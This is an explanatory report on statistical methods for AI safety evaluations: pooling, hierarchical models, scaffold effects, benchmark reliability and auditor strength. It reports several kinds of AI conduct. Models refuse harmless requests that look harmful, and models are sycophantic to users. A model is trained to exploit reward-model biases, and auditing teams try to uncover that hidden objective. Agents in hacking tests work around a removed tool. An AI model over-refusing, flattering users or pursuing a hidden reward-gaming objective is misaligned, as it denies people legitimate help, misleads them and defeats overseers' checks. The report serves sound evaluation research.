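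The network had seen less disagreement in its second exercise, which tested two models in conversation. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. The judge model disagreed with them most often in Japanese, on 18.9% of the responses. The two exercises used different models, tasks and pass criteria, so the gap between them is only weak evidence that agents are harder to make safe and to judge. Annotators' subjectivity seems to have played a small part in the second exercise. In over 80% of the cases where an English response and its counterpart received different labels, the responses differed in content.

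Averages hid weak spots there too. Overall, every language came within about 10 to 15 points of English. But on jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), the acceptance rate in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili was only about 50% for at least one of the models.

For agents, Seah and colleagues conclude that a pass rate for each scenario may be more meaningful than one global rate. France's institute states this more firmly, arguing that success means something different in each scenario. The annotators had already labelled every response, so an evaluator could publish the three rates for each model and language without further annotation.

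### Partial pooling

Splitting the results leaves few tasks in each group. Model A's score of 68% on the 25 unclear or risky requests in English has a standard error of 9 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 86%. In Kiswahili, Model A passed all 13 fraud tasks with hidden instructions and Model B passed none. Miller's formula gives a standard error of zero for both models, which can't be right with only 13 tasks.

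One response is to report nothing for such small groups. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes evalstats, a software package that gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items. This prevents false precision, but a small group may be the one that matters most. Partial pooling instead combines the group's own result with the overall average:

estimate = w × own result + (1 − w) × overall average

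w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here σ²/n is the squared standard error from Miller's formula, with n items and σ² = p(1 − p). The weight w rises from near 0 toward 1 as the unit has more items or as the true differences between units grow.

If Model A passed 57% of the tasks in a language and τ is 7 percentage points, then σ² is 0.57 × 0.43, or 0.245, and σ is about 49.5 points. With 156 tasks, σ²/n is 15.7 squared percentage points, so the weight on the language's own result is 49 / (49 + 15.7), or 0.76. Combining that result with the average of 46% gives an estimate of 0.76 × 57 + 0.24 × 46, or about 54%. If the institutes had run only 25 tasks, σ²/n would be 98, the weight 0.33 and the estimate about 50%. At 50 tasks, the language's own result and the average would count equally.

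Partial pooling moves the estimate and also reduces its uncertainty. If we treat τ and the average as known, the standard error falls from 4.0 to 3.4 points with 156 tasks, and from 9.9 to 5.7 points with 25 tasks.

The assumed τ is realistic. Model A's rates in the nine languages, calculated from the institutes' separate figures, have a standard deviation of roughly 7.5 points, and removing about 4 points of sampling error leaves roughly 6.5. The formula assumes that sampling errors are independent across languages, but the languages shared one set of tasks, as the institutes did in the pilot. An analyst who only wants to compare languages should therefore shrink the results somewhat less.

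### HiBayES

Analysts do not usually know τ or the true overall average in advance. The UK institute's framework, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), estimates both together with each unit's rate. In its simplest form, the number of correct answers in a unit follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin. The framework converts each unit's rate p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which keeps every estimate between 0% and 100%. It then fits a random-effects model to the log-odds, in which the true values follow a bell curve and τ is measured on the log-odds scale.

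The approach is Bayesian, so the analyst also specifies a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. The software draws thousands of combinations of values that fit both the prior and the data, and the spread of the draws gives the uncertainty of each estimate.

Luettgau and colleagues tried this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all the questions gives 78%, close to the reasoning score, because there were more than five times as many reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated overall performance as midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to include both scores. The estimates for each domain barely changed, since each was based on more than a thousand questions.

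The choice of prior can matter a great deal when data are scarce. In that example, the prior for the spread between domains puts about two thirds of its weight on values below 0.1 on the log-odds scale, which is about 2.5 percentage points for rates near 50%. There was enough data to override it. With a few languages and 25 tasks in each, the same prior could pull the estimates much closer to the average than the τ of 7 points did above. Luettgau and colleagues respond to this common criticism by arguing that a prior at least makes its assumption explicit, so others can challenge it. They also recommend checking which results a prior implies before using it.

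*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compared such models with three simpler methods. Methods that ignored the grouping of the data gave biased estimates. On an agent benchmark, the models' estimate of the effect of more reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the estimate from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results to estimate uncertainty. The models are part of the HiBayES software, which the paper promotes, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

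### The cybersecurity tests

The third exercise used HiBayES in a separate cybersecurity strand led by the UK institute. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models, E and F, on 40 hacking tasks from Cybench and 79 from InterCode. The agents attempted each task ten times. The tests measured ability, not safe behaviour. Their main purpose was to find out which settings affect an agent's score, so the teams varied the temperature, the token limit, the instructions and the available tools.

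Ten attempts at one task provide less information than single attempts at ten tasks, because an agent that solves a task once is likely to solve it again. A plain binomial model ignores this. A beta-binomial model gives every task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which can place most tasks near 0% or 100%. If the correlation between attempts is ρ, the variance of the number of successes in m attempts is larger than under the binomial model by a factor of

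1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten attempts and a ρ of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the ten attempts provide less information than two independent tasks. Luettgau and colleagues had found that the beta-binomial model predicted results better on GAIA, a benchmark for agents, where most tasks were solved either on every attempt or on none.

For the hacking exercises, the analysts compared several statistical models and chose a beta-binomial one. It nested the tasks within the two benchmarks, partially pooled the effects of the two AI models and let the effect of temperature differ between them. A version with more layers fitted the data slightly worse.

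The choice of benchmark affected scores the most. With the standard instructions, Model E solved about 68% of InterCode tasks and 11% of Cybench tasks, and Model F solved about 57% and 8%. Pooling all 119 tasks would give Model E a score of 48%, far from its result on either benchmark. Changing the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect, partly because the agents worked around a missing tool, for example by running Python from the command line.

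Higher temperatures reduced Model E's success rate but had no clear effect on Model F's. (The report's closing list of findings swaps the two models, but its statistical results and its section on temperature both show that Model E was the sensitive one.) Averaging the effect across both models would have suggested a moderate decline for each. The difference may come from the set-up rather than the models. The teams limited Model F to its more probable next words, which reduces the influence of temperature, but set no such limit for Model E.

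HiBayES also cannot distinguish failures caused by the agent from failures caused by the test environment. A keyword search of the InterCode logs found signs of a fault in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one task, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A statistical model that receives only passes and failures counts all of these failures as evidence of low ability.

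### The cost of shrinkage

Shrinkage, which moves results towards the average, reduces the typical error across many units but can increase the error for an unusual one. Suppose Model A's true pass rate in one language were 20%, and a test with 25 tasks gave exactly that result. With a weight of one third on that result, the partially pooled estimate would be 37%, so a language in which the model is dangerous would look only slightly weak. The true rate would be 26 points below the average, a gap of almost four times τ. Such a gap is extremely improbable under a bell curve, so the method treats most of it as chance. With 156 tasks the estimate would be 26%, still too high but much closer.

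Shrunken estimates are also less spread out than the true rates, which matters if a regulator counts how many units fall below a limit. Suppose the limit is a pass rate of 35%, the average is 46% and τ is 7 points. About 6% of languages would then have true rates below the limit. In tests of 25 tasks, about 18% of the raw results would fall below it, mostly through chance. Only about 0.3% of the shrunken estimates would, so a regulator relying on them would miss nearly all the languages that need attention.

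Partial pooling also assumes that the analyst has no reason to expect one unit to differ from the rest. Model B's developer claims support for only English, French and Hindi among the nine languages. The model's best result was 35% in French, and pulling that towards its nine-language mean of 23% treats French the same as an unsupported language such as Telugu. An analyst could include language support in the statistical model, which would pull the French result towards the mean of the three supported languages, about 28%. But with only three supported languages, it is hard to know how much support matters.

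An evaluator searching for dangerous units can reduce these problems by calculating the probability that a unit's true rate is below the limit. For the language with 5 passes in 25 tasks, that probability is about one in three, compared with 6% for a language that nobody has tested. A probability that high is a good reason to run more tasks in the language, even though the estimate of 37% would not have triggered an alarm.

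## Six models tested in four deployment set-ups

The network's joint exercises varied the evaluator, the language and the agent's settings. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) varied the scaffold, the software around a model that splits tasks, calls tools and passes text between model calls. Gringras gave six models the same benchmark items with and without scaffolds, so a difference between set-ups can't come from the items or the evaluator. He also preregistered the study, publishing his hypotheses and main statistical tests before collecting the data.

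The first version appeared in March 2026, and a revision in October corrected several of its main results. Of the 62,808 responses in the data set, 2,000 that were supposed to come from Gemini 3 Pro had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gringras removed these and 696 other faulty records, leaving 60,112. The figures below are from the revision unless marked as earlier.

### The set-ups and benchmarks

In the direct set-up, the model answers a question in a single call. The other three set-ups use scaffolds:

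- ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and simple tools, such as a calculator, for up to five rounds.
- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticize the first answer, looking for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content. The first copy may then revise its answer once.
- Map-reduce has the model split the question into sub-questions. Separate calls, known as workers, each answer one sub-question, and a final call combines their answers.

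BBQ tests for social bias with 800 questions about short passages. Some passages are ambiguous, and the correct answer is then that the question can't be answered from the passage. TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. A set of 500 prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench tests whether a model refuses 125 harmful requests and answers 375 harmless ones, many of which look harmful. The last benchmark has 500 items on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. In each item, a user expresses a view and asks for an opinion, and the model passes if it picks the answer that doesn't agree with the user.

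Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, which is also one of the six models tested. Excluding Opus from the results shrinks the overall loss under map-reduce from 7.3 to 5.6 points, but the loss remains highly significant.

### Opposite effects on sycophancy

The table gives the percentage of non-sycophantic answers. Gemini is missing because of the faulty records.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Change under map-reduce |
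|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| Pooled | 33.8 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

In the March version, all three scaffolds appeared to improve the average by 2.1 to 2.5 points. After the correction, only the multi-agent scaffold has a significant effect (2.1 points). The map-reduce results for Opus and Llama 4 hardly changed between versions. That scaffold made Opus much more sycophantic and Llama 4 much less, and the two effects cancel in the pooled figure.

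The five changes under map-reduce have a standard deviation of 12.9 points. Removing about 3 points of sampling error leaves a between-model standard deviation (τ) of roughly 12.5. The prediction interval for another model runs from about −43 to +44 points, so a company planning to use a sixth model in this scaffold learns almost nothing from the average change of +0.4.

An interaction test checks whether chance could explain such differences. The analyst fits a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a safe response from the model and the scaffold. If a scaffold had the same effect on every model, one coefficient per scaffold would be enough. The test adds coefficients that let the effect differ between models. With five models and three scaffolds there are (5 − 1) × 3, or 12, of them. The Wald statistic measures how far they are from zero together:

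W = dᵀ V⁻¹ d

Here d is the list of estimated coefficients and V is the matrix of their sampling variances and covariances. For a single coefficient, W is the squared estimate divided by the squared standard error. If all 12 true values were zero, W would be about 12 on average, and a value as large as the 183.9 Gringras obtained would occur less than once in 10³² studies.

The results for Opus and Llama 4 show why W is so large. Map-reduce lowered the log-odds by 0.71 for Opus and raised them by 1.23 for Llama 4, a difference of 1.94. If we treat all responses as independent, the standard error of that difference is 0.22, so the two effects are almost nine standard errors apart.

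A statistically significant interaction can be trivially small if the sample is large enough. Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the scale. For example, a scaffold that adds 5 percentage points to every model changes the log-odds more for a model that starts at 10% than for one that starts at 50%. Neither objection applies to Opus and Llama 4, because their changes are large and have opposite signs on any scale.

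It is uncertain why the models reacted so differently. Opus repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions for 50.4% of the items, and Llama 4 did so for 25.8%. When Opus repeated them, it resisted the user's view in only 18.7% of its final answers, compared with 46.0% otherwise. Opus may have passed the social pressure on to its workers more often than Llama 4 did. But Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the items in which a model repeats the user's views may differ from the rest in other ways.

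### An equivalence test that passes on average

A non-significant result doesn't show that a scaffold is harmless, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. An equivalence test requires evidence that any difference is small. The analyst chooses a margin in advance, here 2 points in either direction, and declares two set-ups equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin.

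On the pooled data, both ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold pass. The multi-agent scaffold lowered the overall rate by 0.8 points, with an interval from −1.4 to −0.3. The results for each benchmark are less reassuring. The table shows changes from the direct set-up in percentage points, with an asterisk where the test found equivalence. (The benchmark rows use only items with a valid response in both set-ups, so they can differ slightly from simple subtraction.)

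| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2* | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6* | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5* | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3* | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| All responses pooled | −0.8* | −0.8* | −7.3 |

The multi-agent scaffold is equivalent to the direct set-up on only one of the four benchmarks. It passes the pooled test because its gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy largely offset its loss on BBQ, the bias benchmark. A developer who relied on that test would have enabled a scaffold that lowers the BBQ score by more than 7 points.

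Even the BBQ figure combines two opposite changes. Accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on ambiguous passages but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on clear passages, which contain the answer. A critic that looks for bias may push the model to answer "cannot be determined" even when the passage is clear. In a further experiment that supports this explanation, Gringras kept the number of model calls fixed and changed only the review instructions. The strongest instructions to look for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by amounts ranging from 2.3 points for Opus to 22.0 for Mistral. On clear passages, the share of "unknown" answers rose from 9.4% to 31.6%.

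Testing each benchmark separately still hides differences between models, because each result is an average over them. ReAct passes on sycophancy with a change of +0.3 points, but DeepSeek improved by 6.8 points and the other four models got slightly worse. Gringras himself calls the aggregate equivalence misleading in a blog post on the March results, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*.

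Testing every model separately on every benchmark would remedy this, but it takes far more items. With 500 items and a pass rate near 50%, the 90% interval for one model extends about 5 points in each direction, so the model could not pass an equivalence test with a 2-point margin even if the scaffold had no effect. Bringing the interval within the margin would take more than 3,000 items, or fewer if most items get the same result in both set-ups. An evaluator who cannot run enough items should report that equivalence is unproven for each model rather than rely on the pooled test.

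### The missing answer options

Map-reduce lowered the pooled safety rate from 75.9% to 68.6%, or one additional failure for every 14 questions. Gringras found a likely cause by recording what each call received in a sample of runs. Half of the original questions in the sample had visible answer options, but only 8 of 423 worker prompts did. The workers were answering open-ended questions, and the final call had to turn their answers into a choice between A, B and C.

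A separate experiment measured how much the format of a question matters. Five models answered 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. In open-ended form, the rate of safe answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy, from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ and from 79.3% to 85.0% on TruthfulQA. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. (The March version gave 83.0% for multiple-choice BBQ, so the gap on that benchmark has since shrunk from 16.2 to 4.8 points.)

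The format also changed which model looked best. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 led in multiple-choice form with 57.1% against 42.1% for Opus, but Opus led in open-ended form with 75.0% against 60.0%. Part of the difference may come from scoring, because a program checked the multiple-choice answers against a key while a judge model graded the open-ended ones.

To check whether the missing options caused the losses under map-reduce, Gringras put the options back into the workers' prompts for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. Across the five models, 854 of 1,000 answers were safe in the direct set-up, 681 under map-reduce and 784 with the options restored, so restoring the options recovered about 60% of the total loss.

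The revised paper withdraws the blog post's conclusion, based on the earlier figures, that the scaffold effect was really a format effect. The new prompts restored the options and also told the workers to take them into account, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from format and how much from reasoning. It also covers only two benchmarks. Still, if the loss had come only from a damaged ability to reason safely, scores would not have recovered so much when the options were restored.

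### Shares of the variance

Gringras also used a variance decomposition to estimate how much each factor contributes to the variation in the whole data set. The total variation, called the total sum of squares, is the sum of the squared distances of all outcomes from the overall mean. A factor's share, written η² (eta squared), is the fraction of that total that differences between the factor's groups account for. An interaction's share is the fraction that two factors account for together, beyond their separate effects.

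| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5% |
| Model × scaffold | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Remaining variation | 77.6% |

The shares don't add up to exactly 100% because some combinations have no data. The March version gave 19.3% for the benchmark and 0.4% for the scaffold. The study's online dashboard, also titled *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), gave 8.1% for the model. The model's share has fallen by four fifths since then, so its exact size deserves little weight.

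Scaffolds can matter even though they account for only 0.4% of the variance in responses. One of them causes a failure on one question in fourteen. The share is small because it compares the variance between set-ups with the variance of single responses. The pooled safety rates in the four set-ups were 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%, which have a variance of 8.6 squared percentage points, while a single pass/fail response with a 74% chance of passing has a variance of about 1,900. The effect on individual models can be far larger. DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score, for example, varied by 47.5 points between set-ups.

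The benchmark's large share mostly reflects that some benchmarks are harder than others, just as pupils might get lower marks in physics than in history. That alone doesn't make an average score useless for comparing models. Its usefulness depends on whether the models keep the same order from one benchmark to the next.

### The generalizability coefficient

Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, measures this. Suppose each of several models takes the same n benchmarks. The generalizability coefficient of their average scores is

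G = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘᵦ / n)

where σ²ₘ is the variance of the models' true averages over all the benchmarks that an evaluator might have used, and σ²ₘᵦ is the variance of the model-by-benchmark interaction, including sampling error. If G is near 1, the differences between the models' averages would persist with another set of benchmarks. If G is near 0, they come almost entirely from the choice of benchmarks.

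In an invented example, three models take three benchmarks and get these percentages of safe answers:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 85 | 60 | 80 |
| Model B | 90 | 75 | 45 | 70 |
| Model C | 85 | 50 | 45 | 60 |
| Average | 90 | 70 | 50 | 70 |

The variance of the three model averages is 100. To find the interaction, we predict each score from its row and column averages and square the errors. For example, Model A's predicted score on benchmark 1 is 80 + 90 − 70 = 100, so its error is −5. The nine squared errors add up to 250. Dividing by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 degrees of freedom gives σ²ₘᵦ = 62.5. A third of this, 20.8, is the part of the 100 that comes from the choice of benchmarks. That leaves 79.2 for σ²ₘ, so G is 79.2 / 100, or 0.79.

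If models A and C swap their scores on benchmark 3, the averages become 75, 70 and 65, with a variance of only 25, and σ²ₘᵦ rises to 175. A third of 175 is 58.3, which is more than the variance of the averages, so the estimate of σ²ₘ is negative. Analysts set it to zero, which makes G 0. In both versions the benchmarks account for 74% of the total variation. The benchmarks' share therefore doesn't show whether a composite score, one number built from several measures, can rank models reliably.

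The difficulty of the benchmarks does matter if a regulator compares each average with a fixed limit, such as 75%, because an easier set would lift every model above the limit. A related coefficient for such decisions adds the variance between benchmarks, divided by n, to the denominator. It is only 0.35 in the first version of the example, so the same three averages are poor for deciding which models pass, although they are fairly good for ranking them.

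### Is every composite unreliable?

Gringras's study scored each model on every combination of four benchmarks and four set-ups, so the denominator of G also includes the interaction between model and scaffold. The March version reported a G of 0.000, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.752. The blog post concluded from this that no composite safety index built from these data has any reliability, and that reporting results separately is mathematically necessary.

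The interval never supported such a strong claim, because it also included values that would be acceptable for an exam. A G of exactly zero almost certainly means that the estimated variance between models was negative and had been set to zero, as in the second version of the example. The revised coefficient is 0.251, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Gringras now argues only that the data can't show whether a composite is reliable, and that this uncertainty is a reason not to base a release decision on one. This weaker argument is sound, and it leaves whoever proposes a composite to show that it is reliable.

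The coefficient also depends heavily on which benchmarks and models are included. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and 0.37 when Gemini's incomplete results are included. The interval is rough because the bootstrap resamples only the five models with complete results, and a typical resample contains just three or four different models.

The five were also all leading models. If Gringras had added a few old models with weak safety training, σ²ₘ would have grown and the same benchmarks would have produced a higher G. The coefficient describes how well an average separates these particular models, and it would not apply to a regulator trying to pick out careless developers from a much wider field.

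Adding more benchmarks would raise G, but slowly. Gringras estimates that 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds would raise it to 0.51. If nearly all the error comes from the choice of benchmarks, reaching 0.80 would take about 48 benchmarks.

This analysis treats the four benchmarks as a random sample from a large collection of interchangeable safety tests. A buyer may instead care only about the four properties these benchmarks measure and know how much weight to give each. The interaction between model and benchmark is then part of what the buyer wants to measure rather than error, so the weighted average is more reliable. It would be a valid index of those four properties but would provide little information about safety in general.

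A high G would not be enough for a good composite either. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 79% rely mainly on pass/fail rates, which ignore how serious a failure is. It also warns that benchmarks use proxies such as refusal rates instead of real outcomes, and that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. Gringras's four benchmarks are proxies too, and his results can't show whether scores for deception or help with weapons would be more consistent or less.

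### Three dimensions of safety scores

Five models are too few to show whether the changes in rank between benchmarks follow a pattern. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern in the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Two of the four researchers work at the UK institute.

Item response theory, like generalizability theory, comes from educational testing. It estimates the properties of each test item together with the ability of each test-taker. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model with ability θ passes an item is

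P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination a determines how sharply the chance rises around that point. For an item with b = 0 and a = 1, a model with an ability of 1 passes 73% of the time and a model with an ability of −1 passes 27%. If a is 3, the two models pass 95% and 5% of the time, so the item separates them much better. On a benchmark of harmful requests, a pass is usually a refusal, so "ability" means a tendency to refuse.

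The formula accounts for each item's difficulty, so it can place models on one scale even if they answered different items. A plain pass rate would make a model look safer just because it got easier items.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately. For the 134 models with complete scores, they then used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying factors that could produce the observed correlations. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models and fitted the correlations poorly, while three factors explained 77%.

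They named the largest group of benchmarks refusal strictness. It includes HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward a model for refusing harmful requests and correlate with each other at 0.89. It also includes OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful and has correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with the other two. The stricter models did better on harmful requests and worse on harmless ones.

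Averaging benchmarks from this group can hide most of the differences between models. If two standardized scores have a correlation of −0.7, their average has only (1 + 1 − 1.4) / 4, or 15%, of the variance of either one. A model that refuses nearly everything and a model that refuses almost nothing could have similar averages. Gringras's combined set from XSTest and OR-Bench has the same weakness. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2 refused 37.1% of the harmless requests, down from 57.1%, but Llama 4 refused only 83.2% of the harmful ones, down from 94.4%.

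The truthfulness factor is based on TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer and is almost unrelated to refusal strictness. The contextual harm factor is based on AdvBench and Health-ORSC and has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness. These two factors are less certain because each depends on only two benchmarks. Do-Not-Answer is meant to test the refusal of harmful requests, so it is odd that it shares a factor with TruthfulQA. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by matching strings of text, so their shared factor may partly reflect the scoring method. One standard criterion for choosing the number of factors supported two instead of three.

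### One number or a short profile

The two studies are compatible. G counts every change in the models' relative positions as error, whereas factor analysis tests whether those changes follow a pattern. If safety scores have several loosely related dimensions, an average over a few benchmarks depends on which dimensions those benchmarks cover, and G will tend to be low.

The 47% for a single factor counts against the March claim of zero reliability, since it shows that the benchmarks have a good deal in common. But the shared factor is largely strictness, and OR-Bench-Hard scores move in the opposite direction. A composite that captured this factor well would have to give models higher scores for refusing harmless requests, which no buyer would want from a safety score.

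Both results therefore support using a short profile with a separate score for each dimension. Such a profile would also require little testing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues selected three 25-item tests that together recover the three abilities with less than 2% of the items in the full set.

Their three scores would still leave out much of what Gringras found. Only TruthfulQA and items from OR-Bench appear in both studies, and the eight benchmarks in the 192-model study include no dedicated test of social bias or sycophancy. Its models also answered every item directly, without a scaffold. Running the three short tests in each of the four set-ups would take only 300 items per model. But an item's difficulty may change when a scaffold rewrites the question, so an evaluator would first have to re-estimate the item parameters from many models' responses inside each scaffold.

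## Auditors and judge models of different strength

Item response theory can adjust for an item's difficulty because many models answer the same item. But an auditor, human or automated, makes up questions during the conversation and follows up on weak answers, so a skilled auditor in effect sets a harder test than an unskilled one. The score depends on the system's safety, the auditor's skill and how strictly a judge grades the transcript.

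### The same systems under stronger auditors

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, measured how much the auditor and the judge matter. They wrote for buyers, such as a Norwegian public agency, who must choose a language model before anyone has built a labelled safety benchmark for their language and sector. In their software, SimpleAudit, an auditor model receives a scenario and writes the user's side of a conversation with the target, the model under test. A judge model then gives the transcript a grade s from 0 (a critical failure) to 4 (the safest). Over N scenarios, the score is

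score = 100 × Σs / (4N)

The auditors and judges were Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9, 35 and 122 billion parameters, and GPT-5 served as a stronger reference. The three smaller Qwen sizes also served as targets, each in a normal version and an "abliterated" version that had lost its tendency to refuse. The auditor and judge were always at least as large as the target. Every combination ran ten times on eight Norwegian scenarios.

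The researchers compared the three roles by partial η², which divides the variation a factor explains by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. This sum leaves out variation explained by the other factors, so the values don't add up to 100%.

| Data | Target | Auditor | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen auditors and judges, all targets | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Qwen auditors and judges, normal targets only | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
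| GPT-5 added as auditor and judge | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

Gautam and colleagues conclude that the score mainly reflects the target. This conclusion is weakest for normal targets, the ones a buyer compares, because the auditor's value is close to the target's and the confidence intervals just overlap.

A judge that is equally strict with every model barely distorts comparisons, because its strictness cancels when a buyer subtracts one score from another. Changing the auditor, however, affected the differences between models' scores as well as their overall level. The 122-billion-parameter auditor consistently produced lower scores than the 35-billion-parameter one, and with GPT-5 as the auditor, the differences between the normal models' scores nearly disappeared.

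The researchers therefore recommend an auditor whose ability matches the targets'. This suits a buyer who needs a ranking, but the collapse may be the most important result. If a strong auditor can make every candidate fail, the ranking from a weaker auditor holds only for users who push the models no harder than that auditor did. A vendor could also deliberately choose a weak auditor. Gautam and colleagues want evaluators to name the auditor next to every score, so that a reviewer can repeat the audit with a stronger one.

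Small judges made the more basic error of missing severe cases. The smallest judge gave a rating of low or pass to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 rated critical or high in severity. The two largest Qwen judges did this in about 10% of those cases, and GPT-5 did it in 4% when it judged them again.

The study's repeat runs are weaker evidence that scores settle than the researchers suggest. For normal targets, the score from one run typically differed from the ten-run mean by 8.3 points, while the mean of nine runs differed by only 0.9. But those nine runs were among the ten, and that overlap alone would shrink the difference by a factor of nine, from 8.3 to 0.9. If the runs are independent, the mean of a fresh set of ten would typically differ from a scenario's true score by nearly 3 points.

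### Why separation can penalize the better auditor

One way to test an auditor is to check whether it scores normal models higher than abliterated ones. The usual statistic is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen normal run scores higher than a randomly chosen abliterated run. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance.

Suppose a gentle auditor's runs give a normal model scores of 70, 75 and 80 and its abliterated version 5, 10 and 20. The normal model's run scores higher in all nine pairs, so AUROC is 1. A more persistent auditor uncovers real faults in the normal model, whose scores fall to 15, 25 and 30. The abliterated model was already near zero and stays at 5, 10 and 20. The normal model's run now scores higher in only eight of the nine pairs, so the persistent auditor gets a lower AUROC, 0.89, despite finding more faults.

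Gautam and colleagues saw this pattern with the 35-billion judge. When the 122-billion auditor replaced the 35-billion one, AUROC fell from 0.970 to 0.890 for the smallest target, from 0.995 to 0.905 for the middle one and from 1.000 to 0.995 for the largest. These figures only weakly support the explanation, because each compares ten runs with ten and the interval for 0.890 spans 0.71 to 1.00. With the 122-billion judge, the same change of auditor raised AUROC for the smallest target from 0.955 to 1.000.

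A fairer test of two auditors is to give both the same system with a flaw that only the organiser knows about.

### Four teams look for a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic and elsewhere, ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit the known biases of reward models, which score responses during training. Four teams that did not know about this objective then investigated the model. The three teams with the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its responses, did not.

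The result suggests that access matters, but the fourth team also had different members, so differences in skill may explain its failure. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, the team without access would still fail a quarter of the time. To separate the effects of access and skill, an organiser could have every team audit two models with different hidden objectives, one with full access and one without, and vary across teams which model comes with full access.

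The game also shows that a clean report means little unless the reader knows who the auditor was and what access it had. The fourth team could truthfully have reported that it found no hidden objective, and a team with full access would report the same about a model without one.

### Overlapping audits

In ordinary audits nobody knows the right answer, but evaluators can still be compared if they test some of the same systems. In this invented example, a higher score means a safer system:

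| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict auditor | 50 | 40 | not tested |
| Middle auditor | not tested | 70 | 60 |
| Lenient auditor | not tested | not tested | 90 |
| Raw average | 50 | 55 | 75 |

The strict auditor scored A ten points above B, and the middle auditor scored B ten points above C. Each comparison uses a single auditor, and together they put A 20 points above C. The raw averages reverse this order, with C first and A last, because the lenient auditor tested only C, the weakest system, and the strict auditor never tested C.

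The general model is

score = system + evaluator + interaction + error

If we ignore error and the interaction between system and evaluator for now, and set the middle auditor's effect to 0, the systems are at 80, 70 and 60, the strict auditor's effect is −30 and the lenient auditor's is +30. These values reproduce all five scores. An auditor who tests only one system adds nothing to a comparison between systems, because that score is needed to estimate the auditor's own effect. The lenient auditor's 90 therefore doesn't affect the ranking.

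Judge models can differ substantially in how strictly they score. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), twelve judges scored the same essays on a scale from 0 to 1000, and the strictest and most lenient differed by 219 points. On a second set of essays, the judges' spread was 15–33% of the score range, compared with a difference of about 1% between two trained people. New versions of the same judge shifted by up to 133 points on the 1000-point scale, so an evaluator effect estimated for one version may be wrong for the next.

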